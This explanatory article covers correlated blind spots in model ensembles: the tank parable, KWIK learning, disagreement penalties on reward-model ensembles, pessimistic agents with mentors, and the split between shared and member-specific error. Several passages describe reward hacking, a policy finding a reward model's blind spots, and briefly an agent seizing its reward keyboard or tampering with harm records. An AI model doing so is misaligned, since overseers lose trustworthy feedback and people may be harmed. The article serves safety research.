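# Correlated blind spots: when every hypothesis that fits the data agrees and is wrong

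## Several hypotheses, one dataset and a penalty on disagreement

Machine-learning systems usually learn what people want from examples, such as labelled photographs, demonstrations of a task, or pairs of answers with the preferred one marked. Many rules can fit the same examples but give different answers on cases the examples leave out. One approach to safety is therefore to train several models on the same data, compare their outputs on each new case, and treat disagreement as a warning. When the models disagree, the system either asks a person or gives the option a lower score. This approach fails when all the models have learned the same mistake, because they then agree and the system gets no warning. A region of cases where every model agrees and is wrong is called a *correlated blind spot*, because the models share it.

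### The tank classifier

The usual illustration is an old story about tanks. In the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the US army photographed a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks half hidden behind the trees, and trained an early neural network to tell the two sets apart. The network did well, even on pictures from the two sets that had been held out of training, but it failed completely on a new batch. Someone finally noticed that the day with the tanks had been sunny and the day without them cloudy, and that the network had learned to detect shadows.

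This probably never happened. The retellings collected in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* disagree about the decade, the country, the kind of tank and the feature the network used, and none leads back to a primary source. The story probably began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who suggested at a meeting in the early 1960s that a network for spotting tanks had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but nobody showed that he was right. The story is a useful illustration but not evidence. Real cases do exist. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous.

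### Asking which concept the user meant

A person looking at the army's photographs could see that the labels might separate tanks from no tanks, sunny days from cloudy ones, or bright pictures from dim ones, and could ask which the army meant. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article on the reference site Arbital, which covered AI alignment, proposes that a learning system should do the same. Induction is the step from examples to a general rule, and an *inductive ambiguity* is a case where the examples support more than one plausible rule.

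Asking the user about borderline cases, as learning systems had long done, does not solve this. Suppose the system learns brightness first, because it is a very simple concept. A conventional learner would then look for the exact boundary, and might show the user random pixels of intermediate brightness. The user sees no tank in any of them and labels them all negative. The system ends up requiring quite sunny pictures, and its questions never test whether brightness is the right concept. One remedy on Arbital's list is to blank out the learned concept, train again, and see whether a substantially different concept also fits. Another is to look for properties that the positive examples share and the learned concept ignores.

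A commenter on the article doubts that learning is the hard part. The commenter argues that a moderately sophisticated system could predict what a person would say about two rival classifications, so what matters is whether its goals lead it to consult anyone. The reply is that a system can't rely on that ability from the start if it still has to learn what a "user" is or what a user wants. Both sides can be right, because a system may lack the ability early in training and gain it later.

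In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) made identifying inductive ambiguities the first of eight research topics for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. In their version of the parable, the Soviet tanks appear in sunshine and the American tanks under cloud. They want a classifier that recognizes that it has seen no Soviet tank on a cloudy day and asks about that case, but asks questions only when necessary. They also want an unusually strong guarantee that, after some period, the system will make no significant mistakes.

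The framework that came closest was "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. MIRI's 2017 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* explains it as a game. The true rule belongs to a known set of candidate rules, and inputs arrive one at a time. On each input, the learner may either give an answer or output ⊥, for "ambiguous", and then see a label. It loses the whole game if any answer is off by more than a fixed tolerance, and it may use ⊥ only a limited number of times. It wins by keeping every candidate that has done well so far, answering where they all agree to within the tolerance, and outputting ⊥ everywhere else. The candidates "the user cares about tank type" and "the user cares about brightness" would give different answers for a bright picture of an American tank, so the learner would output ⊥ and see the label.

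Taylor and colleagues saw two obstacles. First, efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for very simple sets of candidates, such as small finite sets or linear functions of a few variables. Second, the KWIK guarantee holds only if the set contains a correct candidate. Without one, the remaining candidates may all agree on a wrong answer, and the learner then does not output ⊥. A variant that does not require a correct candidate existed, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear rules.

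### What it means to fit the data

A *hypothesis* is a learned function that returns an answer for each input, such as a label for a photograph or a number for how good an option is. Under the strictest definition, used in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024), a hypothesis $h$ is consistent with an example $(i, o)$ if and only if $h(i) = o$, and the *version space* is the set of hypotheses consistent with every example. This definition is too strict for human judgements, which are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement among human annotators at 60 to 75 percent, so a sensible hypothesis will contradict some of the labels.

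A looser definition allows a margin. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, define the ε-optimal set as

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} \;:\; \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ contains all the functions the learner could return, and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the *risk* of $f$, its average loss over the distribution $p$ from which the training data come. Because the average covers the whole distribution, a model that has only memorized its training examples is not in the set. Developers estimate the risk on held-out examples. When labels are noisy, even the best hypothesis has some risk, and ε must be slightly higher than that. The members of this set are *data-consistent* because they fit as well as anyone can expect, and we have no reason to reject them based on the data.

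Suppose that in the tank story a photograph has only two properties: whether it contains a tank, and whether the weather is sunny or cloudy. Every training photograph shows either a tank in sun or empty woods under cloud. Exactly four hypotheses then have zero risk, and they differ only on the two combinations missing from training.

| The hypothesis outputs "tank" when there is | Tank under cloud | Empty wood in sun |
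|---|---|---|
| a tank | tank | no tank |
| sun | no tank | tank |
| a tank and sun | no tank | no tank |
| a tank or sun | tank | tank |

*Underspecification* means that many hypotheses fit the data but give different answers on new inputs. D'Amour and colleagues found it in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a training run's arbitrary starting values, could score equally well on held-out data but behave differently under stress tests.

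Sunshine in the tank story is a *spurious feature*, a property that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere. The surgical ink is also one, but a doctor may have drawn the mark because of something the photograph doesn't show. A hypothesis that ignores the ink then has a higher risk and, for small ε, drops out of the set of data-consistent hypotheses. For the tanks, the intended hypothesis stays in the set, and the only problem is that training may return a different one. Comparing data-consistent hypotheses can therefore expose the sunshine but can't be relied on to expose the ink.

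With language models, the hypotheses are usually reward models. A *reward model* learns from human judgements, mostly comparisons between responses, to score the outputs of another model. Developers optimize that other model, the *policy*, to get high scores. They commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for a prompt $x$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$. Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

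Reward models are also underspecified. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models at each of several sizes to judge summaries. At the largest size, accuracy on held-out comparisons averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Although the models were interchangeable by that test, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of sixteen summaries was best.

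### Two uses of disagreement

A set of hypotheses whose outputs a system combines is an *ensemble*, and the hypotheses are its *members*. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends using disagreement among members, as a sign of uncertain preferences, to trigger either human review or conservative behaviour.

Human review returns to the Arbital question. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the system drew many pairs of short clips of behaviour, had each member of an ensemble predict which clip a person would prefer, and sent a person the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The method was crude, and on some tasks it made performance worse. Lee and colleagues use a person's answers to choose between hypotheses. If one classifier separates cows from camels by the animal and another by the background of grass or sand, one labelled picture of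 a cow in the desert is enough to show which to keep.

In recent work, robots also tell the person what the question is about. The system in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) detects which aspects of a task the demonstrations left underspecified, such as the distance to a bystander, and requests new demonstrations that focus on them. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead asks the person to choose between two movements that differ only in those aspects, and adds a sentence saying what to look at. In simulation, these questions beat the standard method by up to 30.8 percent when the robot could ask only a few.

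A person cannot answer a question about every candidate response while a policy is training, which is why the other use, lowering the score, needs no one present. Let $r_1, \dots, r_M$ be the scores that $M$ members give to the same response. Four rules for combining them are common:

$$\text{mean:}\quad \bar r = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r_m$$

$$\text{median:}\quad \operatorname{med}(r_1, \dots, r_M)$$

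$$\text{minimum:}\quad \min_m r_m$$

$$\text{mean minus spread:}\quad \bar r - \lambda s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(r_m - \bar r)^2}$$

The term $\lambda s$ is a *disagreement penalty*, a deduction that grows with the spread of the scores. The developer chooses its weight $\lambda$. Eisenstein and colleagues tried all four rules, with $\lambda = 1$. Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance $s^2$ instead, so doubling the spread quadruples the deduction. They do not count the mean as a cautious rule, because a single member that overrates a response can raise the mean. The minimum avoids this problem as long as at least one member does not overrate the response.

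Some made-up scores from five members show the difference. Response A is decent. Response B is poor, but one member badly overrates it. Response C is just as poor, but all five overrate it.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

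The mean ranks B above A, while the other rules rank A above B. The choice of rule doesn't affect C's score, because all four rules return the members' shared score when the members agree.

The scores also need a common zero. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a member could add 10 to every score for a prompt and fit the comparisons equally well. This offset wouldn't change how responses to that prompt rank by mean score, but the minimum would mostly come from whichever member had the lowest offset. So Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training objective that pulls the scores towards zero.

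### What an ensemble reveals on a new input

On any new input, an ensemble's members either agree and are right, disagree, or agree and are wrong. Two of the tank hypotheses are enough to produce all three cases. Suppose one member outputs "tank" whenever there is sun, and the other only when there is both a tank and sun. Both correctly output "tank" for a tank in sunshine, they disagree on an empty wood in sunshine, and both wrongly output "no tank" for a tank under cloud. Someone who sees only the outputs can identify the empty wood as a doubtful case, but can't tell that the members are right about one tank and wrong about the other, because they agree on both.

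Adding members or using cleverer statistics on their scores does not remove this limit, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Each member's score is the true quality of the response plus that member's error. If the true quality were two points lower and every member's error two points higher, all the scores would stay the same, and so would the disagreement. No calculation on the scores can distinguish these two cases, so detecting an error that all members share requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble or a further assumption about how the errors arise.

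Sometimes one reward model in an ensemble makes an error that the others don't, and sometimes they all make the same error. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example of each: an off-topic reply that one member scored as good and the ensemble could mark down, and a long-winded reply that failed to answer the user but that every member rated positively. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) measured how well disagreement tracks error. They sorted held-out comparisons by the variance among five preference models, which predict the better of two responses, and checked the ensemble's verdicts against a language model that stood in for human judgement. The ensemble was right 59.4 percent of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the most disagreement, and 92.0 percent in the tenth with the least. Disagreement therefore predicts error, but only loosely,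 since the ensemble was still right on most of the comparisons that divided its members. A disagreement penalty would hardly affect the errors in the other 8 percent of the low-disagreement tenth, though some of these may be near-ties or mistakes by the stand-in judge. But this test only scored a fixed set of comparisons, whereas training pushes a policy towards high scores, with no penalty where the members agree.

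## How a disagreement penalty can select a shared error

If one member of an ensemble has the true values, the minimum rule protects the system from every option that the other members overrate. Let $v(x)$ be the true value of option $x$, and suppose that member $k$ is correct, so that $r_k(x) = v(x)$ for every option. The minimum over all members can't be higher than member $k$'s score, so

$$\min_m r_m(x) \le v(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

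The system scores each option by the lowest value any member gives it, then picks the option $x^*$ with the highest score. If at least one member is correct, the true value of $x^*$ is at least as high as its score, which is at least as high as any other option's score. So if one option is to do nothing, and every member values it at 0, the system can't choose an option worth less than 0. The developer doesn't need to know which member is correct.

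Reward models trained on comparisons have arbitrary offsets, so the guarantee applies to them only after subtracting each member's score for a fixed reference response from its other scores. The guarantee then covers how much better or worse a response is than the reference.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the same idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the right member is in the minority, the committee's average estimate of an action's risk can be too low, but the highest estimate will still be at least as high as the right member's.

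The guarantee holds if, for each option, at least one member's score is no higher than the true value. This can be a different member for each option, so no member has to be fully correct. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) gives the corresponding condition for a controller that is still learning how its system responds. The controller stays safe, even if the true dynamics lie outside its set of models, as long as the worst case in the set is at least as bad as what really happens.

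### Pessimism over world-models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, developed the worst-case idea into a full design for an agent. Their hypotheses are *world-models*, which predict what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get after each action. The agent starts with a prior probability for each model and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. At each step it takes the most probable models, in order, until together they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total probability, such as 95 percent. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$. The agent then follows the policy

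$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected future reward of policy $\pi$ if world-model $\nu$ is true.

An agent this cautious would hardly explore, so a mentor, either a person or a trusted program, sometimes acts in its place. The agent lets the mentor act when the mentor seems likely to get much more reward than the agent's own worst case, or when the worst case of every policy is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin at each step, with a reward of 1 for heads and ½ for tails, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

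Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event and $w(\mu)$ the prior probability of the true world-model $\mu$. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E \, w(\mu)}.$$

The constant $c_E$ comes from the proof, which uses a second model, $\mu_E$, that matches the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No data can separate the two models before $E$ happens, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value, $c_E$. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ stays in the set. The worst-case value of causing $E$ is then zero, so the agent either prefers another policy or hands over to the mentor.

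The protection comes from $\mu_E$, a model that is probably false but that the data can't rule out. An ensemble would have to meet a high standard to provide the same protection, because it would need a member that gives a low score to each new kind of disaster. The protection also requires extreme caution. If $w(\mu)$ were 0.01 and $c_E$ were 0.001, a 99 percent guarantee would require $\beta$ to be 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a long period before the agent starts could make the true model much more probable, which would relax this requirement.

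The theorem assumes that the set of world-models contains the true one, along with every other model up to some level of computational complexity, and that a program within that level can recognize $E$. It also assumes that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive number, so the worst case of zero never occurs. The theorem allows the mentor to cause $E$, so it rules out a catastrophe only if the mentor would never cause one. The agent is practical to compute only when the set of models is very simple.

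*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the worst case over models with a simpler device. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose, and a mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. Unlike the older design, this one comes with a rate of learning: the agent falls short of the best mentor by more than a small margin on only about $T^{2/3}$ of its first $T$ steps. The safety bound now depends on the length of the shortest program that can recognize the event, rather than on the prior probability of the true environment, and $L$ has to double for each extra bit. The proof about performance still assumes that the agent's prior includes the true environment. The agent is also not computable,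 and because it can't distinguish good novelty from bad, it may avoid achievements that are beyond its mentors.

Bengio and colleagues ran a small experiment to measure how much reward is lost through caution. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and the episode ended in an explosion if a reward went above a threshold. A guardrail blocked any action that was too dangerous according to at least one sufficiently plausible theory. With a broad set of plausible theories, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a narrow set, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. The true theory was always among the candidates, so the experiment does not test what happens when it is missing.

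### Three causes of a blind spot

Suppose the learner's function class includes the true value function and the labels reflect it. The true function then fits the data. If the members represent the set of data-consistent functions well, one of them is close to the true function, so the minimum of their estimates can't be much higher than the true value. When every member badly overrates an option, at least one of these assumptions must be false. The class may exclude the true function, the labels may not reflect it, or the members may be a poor sample of the data-consistent set.

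*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the first cause. A person wants a household robot to carry cups close to the table and pushes its arm to correct it, but none of the robot's hypotheses about what people want includes distance from the table. A robot that keeps a probability for each hypothesis, but none for the possibility that they are all wrong, treats the push as evidence about which one is right.

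Bobu and colleagues have the robot also estimate how well each hypothesis explains the person's behaviour. If the pushes look almost random under every hypothesis, something is missing from the class. This check works only when the missing feature leaves a trace in the data. They note that a richer class may explain each push fairly well, so that the unexplained part is taken for noise. In the tank story, a class whose only concept is the weather would fit every training photograph perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not help. Bengio and colleagues point out that when the true theory is missing, probability concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to those of the true one.

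The second cause is errors in the labels, which may come from a person's mistaken beliefs. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) considers people who write a reward function for a robot based on their beliefs about the task and what the robot can do. The reward would produce the behaviour they want if those beliefs were right, but if they are wrong, hypotheses that fit the reward perfectly will all share the mistake. Afrin and Shihab note a similar risk with labels written by a language model, because training on them can pass on the model's biases.

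Labels can also be corrupted before they reach the system. Cohen and Hutter imagine an operator in Oxford who types the agent's reward on a keyboard. In one world-model, reward is the operator's satisfaction, and in another it is whatever number someone types. Both models fit the data while the operator controls the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that considers both has little reason to seize the keyboard, because the first model predicts that doing so would dissatisfy the operator and lead to a low reward. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and say that the worry deserves more weight than the reassurance.

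Bengio and colleagues show how that protection could end. They compare a theory that predicts when harm *occurs* with one that predicts when someone *records* it. While the records are accurate, the data can't separate the two theories, and a cautious system can keep both. Once a record is wrong, the second theory fits the data better, and the system may discard the true one. The remaining hypotheses may then all predict no harm whenever harm would go unrecorded. The best chance to prevent this is before the first wrong record, when the system still considers the true theory and could avoid tampering with the records, provided that this theory counts tampering as a harm.

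Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the third cause in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They built images by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Networks trained on these images used only the digit. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the photographs between images, the networks' outputs hardly changed, but when they shuffled the digits, performance fell to chance. They also made artificial data with 50 features, each of which was enough to classify every example. One feature needed only a straight boundary, while each of the other 49 needed a boundary with four pieces. The networks used only the simple feature.

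Here the class contains networks that recognize vehicles and are consistent with the labels, but ordinary training doesn't find them. If the user cared about the vehicle, every network that had learned the digit would misclassify a truck joined to a 0. Combining several ordinarily trained networks didn't solve the problem on these datasets.

The cause matters to a developer because better sampling can reliably fix only the third. If the truth is outside the hypothesis class or contradicts the labels, no hypothesis that fits the data can match the truth, although one may still happen to give the bad option a low score.

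### A worked example

Suppose four members score three options. They rate a familiar option correctly, disagree about the second, and all make the same mistake about the third.

| Option | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus $s$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Disputed | 14, 2, 13, 3 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Blind spot | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | −10 |

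The mean and the median select the disputed option, which is worth 2. The two cautious rules, the minimum and the mean minus $s$, select the blind-spot option, which is worth −10, or 12 points less. Without the blind-spot option, the cautious rules would have selected the familiar option, which is worth 3 points more than the disputed one.

Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help. The familiar option scores 5 and the blind spot scores 7 at any weight $\lambda$. The disputed option scores about $8 - 5.5\lambda$, so it falls below the blind spot once $\lambda$ is above about 0.18.

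Now add a fifth member that has the true values.

| Option | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus $s$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Disputed | 14, 2, 13, 3, 2 | 6.8 | 3 | 2 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Blind spot | 7, 7, 7, 7, −10 | 3.6 | 7 | −10 | −3.2 | −10 |

Both cautious rules now select the familiar option, which is the best of the three. The mean still selects the disputed one. The median selects the blind spot, because one low score among five doesn't change the middle score. Majority votes have the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3 percent, because models that erred chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

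The fifth member can shift the choice to the familiar option without scoring the blind spot accurately. A score below 5 is enough under the minimum, and a score below about 3.7 is enough under the mean minus $s$. A single low score has less effect on the mean minus $s$ in a large ensemble. If 99 members score the blind spot 7 and one scores it −10, the mean minus $s$ is 5.1, and the blind spot beats the familiar option again. The minimum would still be −10, but it is just as sensitive to a single member that wrongly gives a good option a very low score.

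### Shared and member-specific error

Afrin and Shihab give the general form of this problem. Consider the responses that a policy might produce for one prompt. Each member scores a response as $v + c + u_m$, where $v$ is the response's true value, $c$ is the *shared error*, and $u_m$ is that member's *member-specific error*. Assume that $c$ and all the $u_m$ average zero over the responses and are independent of one another, and that the $u_m$ have the same variance, $\operatorname{Var}(u)$. Assuming a zero average only sets aside any constant amount by which the members overrate every response to the prompt, since a constant can't affect which response wins.

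The error of the mean score is $c + \bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average of the member-specific errors. Averaging $M$ independent errors divides their variance by $M$ but leaves $c$ as it was, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(c + \bar u) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{M}.$$

Disagreement depends on the differences between each member's score and the mean score. In each difference, both $v$ and $c$ cancel, which leaves $u_m - \bar u$. The expected disagreement is therefore

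$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] = \operatorname{Var}(u) - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{M} = \frac{M-1}{M}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

Only the first formula includes shared error. If an ensemble of four members has $\operatorname{Var}(c) = 4$ and $\operatorname{Var}(u) = 1$, the variance of its mean's error is 4.25 and its expected disagreement is 0.75. For a second ensemble of four, with $\operatorname{Var}(c) = 0$ and $\operatorname{Var}(u) = 16$, the variance is 4 and the expected disagreement is 12. The second ensemble's mean is slightly more accurate, even though its expected disagreement is sixteen times as large.

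Adding models to an ensemble reduces only the part of the average's error that is specific to individual models. When Afrin and Shihab averaged four reward models from three model families, the error fell only about as much as it would have with one and a half independent models. They measured error against another model, and this calculation counts that model's own noise as shared error, so the true equivalent number of independent models may be higher.

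These formulas compare whole ensembles. A penalty depends on something else, which is whether the options that divide a given ensemble are also the ones it gets most wrong. If the errors are Gaussian with the same variances on every option, they are not. The covariance between the average member-specific error and any member's deviation from it is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\bar u,\, u_m - \bar u) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{M} - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{M} = 0.$$

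For jointly Gaussian quantities, zero covariance implies independence, so $\bar u$ is independent of all the deviations and therefore of $s$. The shared error $c$ is also independent of $s$, by assumption. An option with high disagreement is then no more likely to be overrated than one with low disagreement, and subtracting $\lambda s$ only adds noise to the ranking. With four members, $\operatorname{Var}(u) = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.34, compared with 0.5 for $\bar u$.

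A penalty can therefore help only where larger disagreement goes with larger error. This can happen when errors vary more widely for some options than for others. Members may agree closely on options that resemble their training data and disagree widely on others. High disagreement then marks an option whose mean score could be far too high or far too low. Because the system selects high scores, it mostly picks options whose scores are too high, and a penalty counteracts this.

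Errors can also be skewed. If members occasionally overrate an option by a lot, that option gets a high mean and a high spread, and the penalty lowers its score. For independent errors with third central moment $\kappa$, the covariance between $\bar u$ and $s^2$ is $(M-1)\kappa/M^2$, which is positive when the large errors are mostly overestimates. If they are mostly underestimates, the covariance is negative, and the penalty is largest for options that the mean already underrates.

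Both of these effects concern member-specific error. A penalty reduces shared error only if the members also disagree more where their shared error is large. This is plausible when unfamiliar options cause both disagreement and shared error, and it would fit Formenti and colleagues' finding that ensembles are wrong more often when their members disagree. But members can also disagree less where their shared error is large. When every network has learned to use the digit and ignore the vehicle, they all give the same wrong answer for a truck joined to a clear 0. A relation that holds across ordinary options may therefore not hold for the few with the highest scores.

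### Leaving an error in place or steering towards it

When a blind spot wins under a disagreement penalty, the penalty may have made no difference, or it may have caused the bad choice. Option A beats option B under the penalty if

$$\bar r_A - \bar r_B > \lambda\,(s_A - s_B).$$

If the members disagree equally about both options, the right-hand side is zero and the penalty doesn't change their order. This happens with the familiar option and the blind spot in the first table, where the blind spot wins by 7 to 5 at every value of $\lambda$. The penalty doesn't remove the shared error here, but it doesn't make the choice worse.

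*OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a ranking system with this limitation. The system scores candidate lists of items with an ensemble and a disagreement penalty. Its developers start the ensemble members from different initial values and train them on different batches of data to make their errors less alike, but they state that any bias the members share remains uncorrected.

The penalty *steers towards* a shared error when the option that would otherwise win has more disagreement than the blind spot, the deduction is large enough to cancel that option's lead, and the blind spot outscores the remaining options. These conditions hold in the first table, where the penalty deducts 5.5 points from the disputed option and nothing from the blind spot. Whether steering does harm depends on the true value of the rejected option. If the disputed option had been worth −20, moving to the blind spot would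 have improved the result by 10 points.

A limited set of ordinary candidates may contain no blind spots, and a disagreement penalty can then work as intended. Optimization makes the penalty more likely to steer the choice toward a blind spot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy trained against a learned model searches for actions with high predicted returns, and so can find the model's blind spots. A disagreement penalty lowers the reward for disputed options during this search but leaves the reward for blind spots unchanged. How much shared error a search can exploit also depends on how many candidates it examines, and Afrin and Shihab derive a bound for this.

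To find out whether a penalty is steering selection toward shared errors, a developer has to run the same ensemble members with and without it and compare the true quality of the options they select. *OneTrans-GSR* compares a single reward model with the full ensemble system and notes that this does not isolate the penalty's effect. Low disagreement on the selected options doesn't answer the question either, because moving the choice from a disputed option to a blind spot lowers disagreement just as much as moving it to a familiar option.

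## Choosing what the members differ in

A disagreement penalty can only catch an error that some members don't make, so a developer has to decide how the members' training will differ. Most reward models begin as a general language model, which learns to predict text from a large corpus during *pretraining*. The developer then replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single score and *fine-tunes* the model on human comparisons.

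Ensembles take the fewest resources when their members differ only in the random starting values of the new final layer. With progressively more resources, a developer can also vary the sample of comparisons, the seed of the whole fine-tuning run, the seed of the pretraining run, or the model's architecture and provider. Members share everything up to the stage where their training diverges, including any mistakes from earlier stages.

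### One network with several final layers

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) had ten reward models score the same correct answer to the question of who created Superman. The scores varied widely, even though the models were trained on the same data with the same settings. A later version of the study, *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured the spread on four sets of test prompts. The ten scores for a good response, on a scale from 1 to 20, had a median variance between 3.81 and 5.14 depending on the set, which is a standard deviation of about 2.

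Much of this spread doesn't affect which response wins. Across the ten models, the difference between a good response's score and a bad one's had a median variance of 1.38 for chat prompts and 0.01 for reasoning prompts. If a model's deviations on the two responses were unrelated, the difference would have about twice the variance of a single score, but on reasoning prompts its variance was less than a hundredth of a single score's.

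The ten models were in fact ten final layers on one shared network. Let $z(x,y)$ be the list of 2,048 numbers with which the network represents a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Each member multiplies these numbers by its own weights $w_m$ and adds up the results:

$$r_m(x,y) = w_m^\top z(x,y).$$

The team first trained the network with one final layer, which took 51 hours. They then froze the network, added nine more layers and trained only the ten layers, which took 7 hours.

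Training on comparisons depends only on $w_m^\top\big(z(x,y_1) - z(x,y_2)\big)$. Whatever the two responses have in common, such as the prompt, cancels out. Training therefore has little effect on the weights for those common parts, which can stay close to their random starting values in each layer. This probably explains why the scores vary so much more than the differences between them.

New final layers can show which weights the comparisons leave undetermined, but they can't recover anything missing from the network's representation. If a right answer and a wrong one produce the same $z$, every member gives them the same score. With a frozen network, the training objective is also convex, so members can't settle in separate local minima, and longer training tends to make them more alike.

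This kind of disagreement takes little compute, and it can still help against errors that are specific to one layer. In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues put twenty final layers on one network, trained the network along with them, and used one layer at a time as the reward for a policy with 7 billion parameters. They measured the results with a separate reward model. With plain scores, between 28 and 64 percent of the trained policies were no better than the starting policy, depending on how far they had moved from it. When the team instead subtracted a baseline from each score and divided the result by the variance among the other nineteen layers, only 5 to 7 percent were no better.

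Individually, the layers averaged only 58.6 percent accuracy on held-out comparisons, so there was a lot of layer-specific error to remove. Dividing by the variance would not help with an error that all twenty layers share.

The members can also differ throughout the network, which takes slightly more computing resources. *LoRA* does this by adding a small set of trainable adjustments to many layers while leaving the original weights frozen. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective than ensembles of final layers against *reward hacking*, where a policy gets high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors.

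### Resampling the comparisons

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, varied both the final layer and the data. They started every member from the same pretrained language model, gave each one its own random final layer, and fine-tuned the whole network on human comparisons of summaries. For each member, they also gave every comparison a random weight of 0 or 2, so each member learned from about half the comparisons.

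They first tested whether disagreement could identify the most useful comparisons to label. The system repeatedly drew sixteen random candidates and picked the one on which the members' predictions varied most, until it had 4,096 labels. Reward models trained on these labels were no more accurate than models trained on labels for randomly chosen comparisons. A similar method had helped on about three quarters of the tasks in the 2017 work on simulated robots and Atari games, where the networks did not start from a pretrained model.

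This failure could have had other causes. For example, random comparisons might be nearly as informative as any others. So Gleave and Irving also measured how well disagreement tracks error. They trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in error. Resampling the data made no significant difference.

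A larger ensemble gives a more precise estimate of how much models trained in this way vary, which probably explains why the correlation rose, but it doesn't change what all such models have in common. Gleave and Irving suspected that the problem came from starting every member from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because the model stays close to its pretrained state, which also keeps the members close to one another. They suggested pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one, but did not test this.

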